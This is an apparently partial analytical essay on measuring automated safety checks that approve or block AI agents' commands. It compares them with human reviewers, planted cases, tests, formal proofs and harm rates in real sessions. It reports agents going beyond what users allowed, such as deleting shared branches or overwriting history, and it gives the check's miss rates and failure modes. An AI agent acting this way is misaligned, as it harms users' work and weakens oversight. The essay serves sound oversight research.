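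In a hypothetical case, one reviewer and two model judges are each right 80% of the time. The reviewer's errors are independent of the models', but the models share most of their errors and agree on 95% of cases. Each model agrees with the reviewer on 68%. The three-judge calculation then estimates accuracy at 97% for each model and 69% for the reviewer. An operator who trusted these figures might replace the reviewer with a model that is no more accurate.

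Real model judges share many errors, as the model comparisons in an earlier section showed. When Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene method to nine of them, it matched the answer key on 70.7% of cases in one dataset, slightly less than the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset, it beat the majority vote by only 0.8 percentage points. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, hardly helped either.

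A whole panel can also agree for reasons unrelated to what the tester wants to measure. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 article summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. On average, one model judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average rating had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79, so noise among the crowdworkers did not cause the low correlation. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

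The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability, which would raise the correlation here from 0.04 only to about 0.044. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but barely varied with the system that wrote the summary, so they were of little use for comparing systems. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts had seen one another's scores before their final round, which may have increased their agreement.

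If a tester drops the assumption of independent errors, the result is a range instead of a single figure. If a check agrees with an 80% accurate reviewer on 74% of cases, it is 90% accurate when their errors are independent, 54% when it repeats all of the reviewer's mistakes, and 94% when it repeats none. To narrow that range, the tester needs some cases with known answers, which show how often the check repeats the reviewer's mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of these to test their own assumptions. If the set showed that the check repeats a quarter of the reviewer's mistakes, the check would be 84% accurate.

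## Measuring an automated check against people

Most operators have no such set of known answers, so they compare the check with people instead. According to step 4 of the argument, they should compare it with reviewers as they actually perform, not with a flawless person. Operators still have to choose among three standards, and a check can meet one and fail another.

An operator can compare the check with the people it would replace, working as they do now. Brandwine's remarks suggest this comparison, as does a US court ruling on software that sorts documents for lawsuits. It fits the operator's decision, because these people will keep doing the job if the check doesn't. It also means that a check does well if it improves on current practice, however bad that practice is.

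A careful expert with plenty of time is a much harder standard for an automated check to meet. Anthropic has this standard in mind when it warns against using its check in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems. The comparison favors reviewers who pay attention and know the context. It doesn't account for the check's consistency on the 200th command of the day, when few experts would still be alert.

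An adjudicated panel consists of several reviewers and a senior person who settles their disagreements. Researchers often prefer it because it removes much of the individual reviewers' noise. Nobody would convene a panel for every command, so panels are used to score automated checks, not to replace them. A check scores well by matching the panel's conventions, including any mistakes the panel's members share.

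### One miss rate, two verdicts

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the check that approves or blocks commands in Claude Code. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and Anthropic counts these blocks as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 29%.

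Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test set contains only overreach that a person noticed. The test can't show whether the check catches overreach that people miss. If the check tends to miss it too, the 17% miss rate is too low.

Whether 17% is acceptable, Anthropic writes, depends on the comparison. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous.

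| Who approves the commands | Share of dangerous commands missed | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10 |
| A user who clicks through | 86% | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's check | 17% | 1.7 |
| A user who reads every command | 5% | 0.5 |

The 86% comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers, and the 5% is an assumption. Switching to the check removes four fifths of the danger for the user who clicks through, but more than triples it for the user who reads everything. However, reading 10,000 commands at 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, and few people would still miss only 5% by the end.

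The figures also come from different cases. The testers saw clearly dangerous commands, and a later version of the check missed 11% of them. The 52 real incidents were probably subtler, and nobody has measured how many of them an ordinary user would have stopped.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A careful user has an advantage over any panel because the user knows what the request meant, while a panel reading the record afterwards would have to infer it, as the check did.

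Which version of the check is better can depend on the kind of user it is compared with. Anthropic's check has two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, then a slower stage reasons about those and clears most of them. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. With that many interruptions, a user who tends to approve prompts without reading them would go back to doing so. A careful user might prefer the filter alone, because they would have to read only about 860 of the 10,000 commands.

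### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing miss rates requires known answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide without them whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too. Applied to reviewers of commands, the test works like this:

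1. Leave out one reviewer, say A, and use the other reviewers' verdicts as the reference.
2. For each command, see whether A or the model matches more of the others. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of commands on which the model is at least as close to the others as A is, and the share on which A is at least as close as the model.
4. Subtract a margin from A's share, because the model is cheaper. The model beats A if its own share is significantly higher than what remains.
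5. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 commands, the model is closer than A on 8, A is closer on 15, and they tie on 77. The model is then at least as close as A on 85% of commands, and A is at least as close as the model on 92%, so the model is 7 percentage points behind. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The model counts as beating A with a margin of 0.2 but not with 0.1, because when the gap measured on 100 commands is 7 points, the true gap could easily be 10.

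The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values on ten datasets, four models passed almost everywhere with margins above 0.3 and failed almost everywhere with margins below 0.05. Experts get the largest margin because their time costs the most. This is backwards for a safety check, since it makes the test most lenient where the reviewers are best. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to choose a different margin if mistakes would have serious consequences, as long as they justify it.

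Dangerous commands are rare, so a program that approves everything can pass the test. If 2 of 100 commands are dangerous and every reviewer blocks both, the program still does at least as well as each reviewer on the other 98. That puts it only 2 points behind, so it passes even with the crowdworkers' margin. Something similar happened in one of the ten datasets, where people gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The only model that passed on consistency was a small Mistral model, which also gave mostly top scores. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare labels, and an operator testing a safety check would need to do so.

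### Replacing one answer at a time

The test also requires the same people to label every item, but reviewers in a company usually handle different cases. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. For each item, the tester draws three human answers at random and replaces one of them with the model's. The tester then measures agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) among the all-human answers and among the mixed ones, and repeats the whole procedure on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The model passes if the tester can be confident that agreement has fallen by no more than this margin:

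margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.80, the test allows it to drop by up to 0.02 when one answer in three is replaced. If human agreement is 0.30, the allowed drop is 0.07. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin, not a larger one, when annotators are unreliable. With the larger margin, a model that answered at random could pass in simulations when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

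Alpha corrects for chance, so this method handles rare cases better. In the example with 2 dangerous commands in 100, replacing one reviewer with the program that approves everything would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.5, and the program would fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. Passing on one task is therefore poor evidence that a model can replace people on another.

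On a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when the testers drew answers from all the annotators. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Likeness and correctness

A model passes either test by resembling the annotators, whether or not they are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model in their test repeats the majority vote. Suppose three reviewers agree on all 100 commands, including ten disguised deletions that they wrongly approve. A perfect check blocks those ten, scores 10 points below each reviewer, and fails with a margin of 0.1. A check that makes the same ten mistakes passes. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

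Resemblance to people is still useful evidence if the people are usually right. In one of the 20 datasets, people identified small pictures whose correct labels are known, and they were right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Majority votes are a poor reference when reviewers click through without paying attention. If three of Anthropic's testers had voted on each dangerous command, and their attention had lapsed independently, the majority would have blocked about 5%. Measured against those votes, a check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands would look much worse than one that approved everything. Step 4 makes sense if current reviewers are the alternative to the check, but treating their verdicts as the correct answers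 would give a check credit for approving the dangerous commands they missed.

Calderon and colleagues outline a variant in which the annotators being compared with the model don't also set the standard. One trusted expert labels a small set of items, and the tester sees whether the model or ordinary annotators come closer to the expert's labels. For example, an operator could have a careful engineer judge 100 commands, then compare the engineer's judgements with those of the check and the usual reviewers. The result would depend on one person's judgement, and hiring poor reviewers would make the check look good.

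### Document review in US lawsuits

Lawyers argued about these yardsticks long before language models could approve commands. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and companies used to pay lawyers to read every document. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, observed that lawyers typically treated human review as the gold standard for software that picks out the relevant ones.

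*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) tested that standard on documents from Verizon's takeover of the telephone company MCI. The original review of 1.6 million documents took 225 lawyers four months and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, two new teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 documents. Two commercial software systems sorted the whole collection.

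US law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. Roitblat and colleagues assumed that the usual human review was reasonable, so software that matched it would be reasonable too. The two human teams agreed with the original review on 75.6% and 72.0% of documents, while the two software systems agreed with it on 83.2% and 83.6%. They concluded that software could be a reasonable substitute for human review.

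Raw agreement means little here, because a program that marked every document irrelevant would have matched the original review on 90% of the sample. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is still higher for the software (0.25 and 0.29) than for the teams (0.16 and 0.15). The systems agreed more with the original review because they flagged fewer of the documents that the lawyers had called irrelevant, not because they found more of those called relevant.

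Some of those other documents may have been relevant ones that the original lawyers missed. Oot, a co-author and senior lawyer at Verizon, settled the two teams' disagreements, after which 16% of the documents that the original review had rejected counted as relevant. Roitblat and colleagues also point out that software can agree more with a noisy standard simply because it adds less noise.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used the same data to show how much the choice of answer key affects scores. It measured performance with F1, which combines recall and precision and stays close to the lower of the two. One human team scored 28% with the original review as the answer key and 68% with the adjudicated answers. The software scored 34% and 38% against the original review. Changing the key therefore moved the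 team's score by 40 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for replacing the team with software. The adjudicated answers inflated the teams' scores because when both teams agreed, their answer counted as correct.

Grossman and Cormack compared software-assisted and manual review on the same requests, using a 2009 public competition based on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. In five software-assisted searches, people read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the 836,165 documents. On average, the searches found 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they returned were relevant. Grossman and Cormack concluded that the competition's human assessors would have done worse even if they had read every document.

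The answer key in that competition may have favoured the software teams. Assessors labelled a sample of documents, and the teams could appeal against any label to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final. Nobody appealed on the assessors' behalf, and a label stood if no team objected. Cormack had also worked on four of the five searches. However, an appeal succeeded only if the senior lawyer agreed.

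Four years later, Judge Andrew Peck (2015) argued for the lower standard in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, calling it "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review". TAR, or technology-assisted review, is the kind of software Grossman and Cormack had studied. Peck reasoned that if courts demanded more of the software, companies would avoid it for fear of spending more on legal arguments about it than it saved them.

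The two sides in that case had already agreed on how to use the software, so Peck was not settling a dispute about its quality. He also described ways to test the result, such as estimating recall at the end and checking a sample of the rejected documents. Software can therefore be tested directly for errors even if it is held to no higher standard than people.

Legal document review is a weaker precedent for checking an AI agent's commands. The opposing side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to look for gaps and can ask the court to order a further search. A missed document may still be useful when it turns up late. When a check lets an agent delete a database, there may be no opponent looking for the mistake and no way to undo it.

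### A floor under the comparison

Companies that run large exams have used software to score essays for decades, often alongside a human marker. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service published thresholds for this in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

- The software's agreement with human scores must be at least 0.70 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The ordinary correlation must also reach 0.70.
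- This agreement may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two human markers.
- The software's average score may differ from the human average by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.10 within any subgroup of test-takers.

If two human markers agree at a correlation of 0.90, the software must reach 0.80. If they agree at only 0.60, it must still reach 0.70, so poor human marking doesn't lower the requirement below that. At 0.70, the software accounts for about half of the variation in human scores.

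The floor also excludes tasks on which human markers are too inconsistent. If two markers' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, even a perfect program's scores can correlate with one marker's at only √r. When r is below 0.49, √r is below the 0.70 floor, so no program whose errors are independent of the marker's can pass. An exam company would then have to improve its human marking before it could approve any software.

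These thresholds still measure how closely a check matches people, and they suit essay marking better than detecting rare dangers. An operator checking commands could use the same structure, setting a maximum miss rate as well as comparing the check with current reviewers. Document review had no agreed minimum standard for years. In *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*, Grossman and Cormack wrote that, as of January 2021, no recognised body was setting standards for such software or certifying it.

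### What happens when the bar is low

Judging automated checks against poor human reviewers can perpetuate poor oversight. A check that stops 20% of dangerous commands would outperform Anthropic's testers, and once it is in use, the operator has less reason to pay for a better one. The people it replaced lose practice, so they become an even easier standard for the next check to meet. Operators may also stop comparing checks with people and compare each new version with the last. If each version is allowed to miss 10% more commands than the one before, a miss rate of 17% becomes 27% after five replacements. Medical statisticians use the term biocreep for a similar danger in trials where each new drug only has to be nearly as good as its predecessor.

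Comparing miss rates also leaves out how many commands the agent runs. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves 100 commands a day and misses 86% of the dangerous ones lets through about 0.09 a day. If a check with a 17% miss rate lets the agent run 1,000 commands a day, about 0.17 dangerous commands get through. That is about twice as many per day, even though the check's miss rate is five times lower.

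One reply, following Peck, is that demanding perfection keeps the worse system in place. Suppose an operator whose users click through sees a steady ten dangerous commands a month and waits six months for a check that misses only 5%. About 52 will run during the wait, compared with about 10 if the operator had immediately installed the check that misses 17%. That is a strong case for installing an imperfect check now while continuing to improve it.

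The reply leaves out options other than the check and the inattentive user. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can't reach anything valuable, although it takes work to set up and interferes with tasks that need network access. An operator may be able to run the agent there, or have a careful engineer approve the few commands that could do serious harm. Either option is better than relying on the inattentive user, so for an operator who has one of them, outperforming that user isn't enough to justify the check.

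## Measuring an automated check against known answers and results

An operator can also test a check without asking reviewers to judge each case. The operator can plant cases with known answers, rely on software tests or formal proofs, or count the harm that occurs in real use. All of these methods still need human judgement, but people usually apply it at a different point, with more time to think.

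### Planted cases

A planted case has a known answer because someone designed it that way. A tester writes a command that would delete a customer database, inserts it among an agent's ordinary commands and records whether the check blocks it, much as Anthropic's research vendor did with its 1,053 testers. If the check misses x of n planted commands, its measured miss rate m is x/n, with a standard error of

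√(m(1 − m) / n)

A check that misses 20 of 200 commands has a measured miss rate of 10% and a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so its true miss rate on such commands is probably between 6% and 14%.

If the check catches all n planted commands, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the highest miss rate, m, that would still produce a perfect score in one test out of 20. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an m of roughly 3/n. A check therefore has to catch about 300 planted commands without a miss before the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to read about 300,000 real commands to find 300 dangerous ones.

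The calculation is valid only if the 300 commands are a fair sample of the dangers the operator cares about. Three hundred variations on one deletion command would show little about whether the check detects password theft.

Airports have long tested people in this way. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was artificial. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require airports to use the method, and screeners who score too low must retrain.

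*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. The Spearman–Brown formula predicted the answer well. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7 and 481 for 0.9. If the same numbers applied to someone who reviews 100 commands a day, three of them planted, reaching 0.7 would take about eight weeks and 0.9 about eight months. An automated check can go through 481 planted commands in an afternoon.

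The airport also hired people to try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored well on planted images also did better in these covert tests, so the planted-image scores reflected some real detection skill. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted images. After Buser and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. A tester can therefore greatly change the measured miss rate by choosing easier or harder cases.

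One reason for the gap may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a quarter showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and about a quarter showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of the two. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding real guns.

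Airports plant threat images partly because people miss fewer threats when threats are more common, so a score measured with planted cases may overstate how well reviewers do without them. If an operator plants cases while comparing reviewers with an automated check and then stops, the reviewers may go back to missing more.

An automated check has no such habits, but planted cases can still mislead its developers. In March 2026 Anthropic tested its command check on 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data out of a company, and the check missed 5.7%. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach described in the previous section, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number". The result of the larger test is more precise, to within about 1.5 percentage points, but it is for a different and perhaps easier problem. The real cases often depended on whether a vague request had authorised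 the action, while few users would knowingly authorise a data leak.

Planted cases can also be harder than real ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this figure does not apply to ordinary use.

The tester who writes the cases has to decide which commands count as dangerous, which is easy for a command that deletes a customer database without permission. It is harder in an incident Anthropic describes, where a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To plant a case like this, the tester has to write the user's request as well as the command and decide what the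 request permits. A few careful people can spend 20 minutes on that decision because they need to make it only once. If they still disagree, they can leave the case out, but the set will then contain too few of the ambiguous requests that Anthropic's check handles worst.

An operator can't measure how often a check blocks harmless commands by testing it only on dangerous ones. The airport's system had a similar gap, because it recorded only hits and misses on planted threats. The operator therefore also needs to plant harmless commands that look alarming.

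### Software tests

Programmers often use tests to decide whether code is acceptable. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the AI-written patches that maintainers reviewed, uses two kinds. One kind fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test, and no reviewer has to judge it.

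But the tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a good solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three faults.

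The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Selecting problems the model often failed also made the audit better at finding tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones.

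OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. All three models it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. This makes faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` will pass, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. Because of the faulty tests and the leaked answers, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

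OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete fixes can pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

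The audits relied on human judgement at each stage. Three experts reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but faulty tests still got through. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks flagged by automated screening and judged 249 to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. The engineers reported weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers and the automated audit therefore disagreed most about tests that let bad work through, which is the more dangerous error in a safety check.

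More AI-written tests don't necessarily solve the problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tried an instruction to look for whatever the visible tests didn't cover. Over eight readings, the share of known defects that the audit caught rose from 30% to 61%, but the share of correct code that it wrongly blocked rose from 16% to 37%. The study also found that generating more tests and checking whether they agree doesn't reliably identify a wrong one. Tests written by one model may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

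### Computer-checked proofs

A formal proof, in which a program checks every step, can rule out mistakes that no finite set of tests would find. Writing one used to be very slow. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

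In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a proof checker, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the withdrawn three did not. Lean would normally reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign. The withdrawals reflect only errors found within a day, so they can't show how many of the other unchecked manuscripts are wrong.

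Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would eventually show up. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no such n would exist, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

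According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

Checking that a formal statement is correct can be a large job in itself. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but such evidence is weaker than the certainty people associate with a formal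 proof.

The proof checker can be faulty too. Lean (2026) announced in July that it had fixed a bug that could make the checker accept a false theorem. Such bugs seem to be a much smaller problem than misunderstood statements, because many people use the same checker, while each new theorem needs a new statement.

An operator could formally prove some properties of an AI agent's work, such as that a program never writes outside its own folder. People would still have to decide whether that property is what they mean by safe. Nobody has a formal statement of "the user would have wanted this" to prove.

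### Harm in real sessions

Operators ultimately care whether people suffer less harm with the check than without it. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and how severe the harm was, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was lower with the automated check at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

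This is better evidence than a planted command in one respect, because real users' work was at risk. But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in either group. The following invented figures would give the same percentages.

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
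| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example the two groups have the same amount of serious harm, and the automated check looks better only because the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions. That could happen if sessions with the automated check run longer and so contain more actions that might trigger a flag. The safety systems could also have flagged fewer of its harmless sessions, in which case its real advantage is larger than it looks. Publishing the number of sessions in each group would settle much of this, but it wouldn't show how much harm the safety systems failed to flag.

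The grading could also favour the check. If the grader shares the check's tendency to mistake a vague request for consent, it will treat some of the harm the check let through as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Anthropic could test for this by having people grade a sample of sessions from each group. That test would also depend on human judgement, because those people would need to agree on what counts as serious and what the user had asked for.

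The most difficult problem is that users mostly chose their own mode. Suppose serious harm appears in 10% of flagged sessions that involve a live company system and 1% of the rest, regardless of mode. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the automated ones involve such a system, serious harm will appear in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones, even though the mode makes no difference. People may well choose manual approval when the stakes are high. But the people who choose it may also be more careful, which would make manual approval look safer than it is for everyone else. The sample came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and these may include few of the companies with the most to lose.

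Repeating the comparison now would bring a different selection problem. In May and June, the people with the automated check had opted in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that, on every plan, sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor now start with the automated check, so people who approve commands manually today have mostly opted out.

Anthropic's change to the default allows a better comparison. On 14 August it began making the check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, but kept it optional for large companies. An analyst could measure how much the rate of harm changed in the first group after that date and subtract the change in the second. The comparison should include everyone on each plan, whichever mode they used, so that individual choices don't distort it. The result would still be wrong if something else, such as a new model, affected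 the two groups differently.

### A randomised comparison

A randomised trial would remove most of the selection problem. Anthropic or a large customer could ask for volunteers and randomly assign each one to start with manual approval or the automated check. It should randomise people rather than single commands, because the habit of clicking "approve" builds up over many prompts. Where colleagues share a codebase, it should assign the whole team to one mode, since one person's accident can damage everyone's work.

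Some volunteers would switch modes, but the analyst should still count them in their randomly assigned group. If the analyst removed people from the manual-approval group because they found it tiresome and switched, only the more patient reviewers would remain, and manual approval would look safer than it is for the average user.

The trial should sample at random from all the volunteers' sessions, not from those flagged by a safety system. Before grading, someone should remove the approval prompts and block messages from the records so that graders can't tell which mode was used. The main result would be the amount of serious unrequested harm per completed task and per session. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users with the automated check submit about 25% more code changes, so the count of harms per person could rise even if each change became safer. The trial should also record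 how often each mode stopped harmless work.

The difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of harm, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 with manual approval and half as many with the check, n is about 47,000 sessions per group. The number needed would be higher in practice because one person's sessions resemble each other. At ten minutes each, grading 94,000 sessions by hand would take nearly 16,000 hours. It would be more practical for a model to grade them all, and for people to then grade every session in which it finds harm and a random sample of the rest, which shows how much harm the model misses.

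A test environment is cheaper and allows a closer comparison. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) replaces only the step that approves or blocks a command, so different automated approvers judge the same commands, and it reverses any command that an approver blocks. Researchers could also have a person approve or block the commands. But after the first block, the agent usually tries something else, so the sessions will start to differ. Like Anthropic's testers, people would also have less at stake than in real use.

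If serious harm were ten times rarer, the trial would need about ten times as many sessions. Even a large trial might not include an accident that happens once in a million sessions. An operator would still need planted cases for accidents that rare, and those cases may not resemble real ones.

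## Who decides and who answers for the decision

A trial could show that an automated check misses fewer dangerous commands than people do, but it wouldn't settle which verdict should count when they differ. "Standard" can mean the best available evidence of what is right, or the authority whose decision everyone has to follow. Someone can hold that authority without being the most consistent judge.

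In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that he and his colleagues on the US Supreme Court were "infallible only because we are final". He added that a higher court, if one existed, would reverse a substantial share of the Supreme Court's own reversals. Similarly, a second NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. The Supreme Court's decisions are still final, partly because disputes have to end at some point.

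The philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a scorer's ruling settles the score of a game but can still be wrong, because the players are following a rule about what counts as a goal. If a goal were whatever the scorer said it was, they would be playing a different game. Similarly, a user who approves a command settles whether it runs, but the approval doesn't make the command safe. A tester who uses the approval as the answer key is treating the user's authority to decide as evidence that the decision was right.

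### The case for a human last word

Brandwine's remark about inconsistency is about how far people's judgments can serve as evidence, and it leaves open whether people should have the final say. The oldest argument that they should is that people can be held responsible. A 1979 training manual quoted in IBM's *AI decision-making* warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that it must never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes an applicant who may not learn why a computer made its decision, can't challenge the computer directly and would gain nothing by blaming it. A human official can explain the decision, apologise for it or lose their job over it.

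Masley takes the opposite view in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, arguing that engineers can record everything a program does and replace it for being slightly slow, which would be a monstrous way to treat a colleague. The argument holds for correcting mistakes, but replacing a program doesn't compensate anyone it has harmed, and a person or company still has to decide to replace it.

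The argument from responsibility requires someone to answer for a program's decisions, but it doesn't require a person to approve each one. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. So a company can be liable for an output that none of its employees has read.

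People can also notice that the criteria are wrong. Suppose an agent sends payment reminders, and a check confirms that the amount, address and tone are right. If the agent sends accurate, polite reminders to the families of customers who have just died, every message passes. Someone who read a few of them would probably see that the policy needs another rule, but a tester who scored reviewers against the written policy would count that person's objection as a false alarm.

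A model judge might raise the same concern if prompted to, but the company would still have to decide whether to change the policy. To benefit from people's insight here, it needs staff who read a sample of the agent's work and have the authority to rewrite the rules. Having them approve every message under the old rules would add little.

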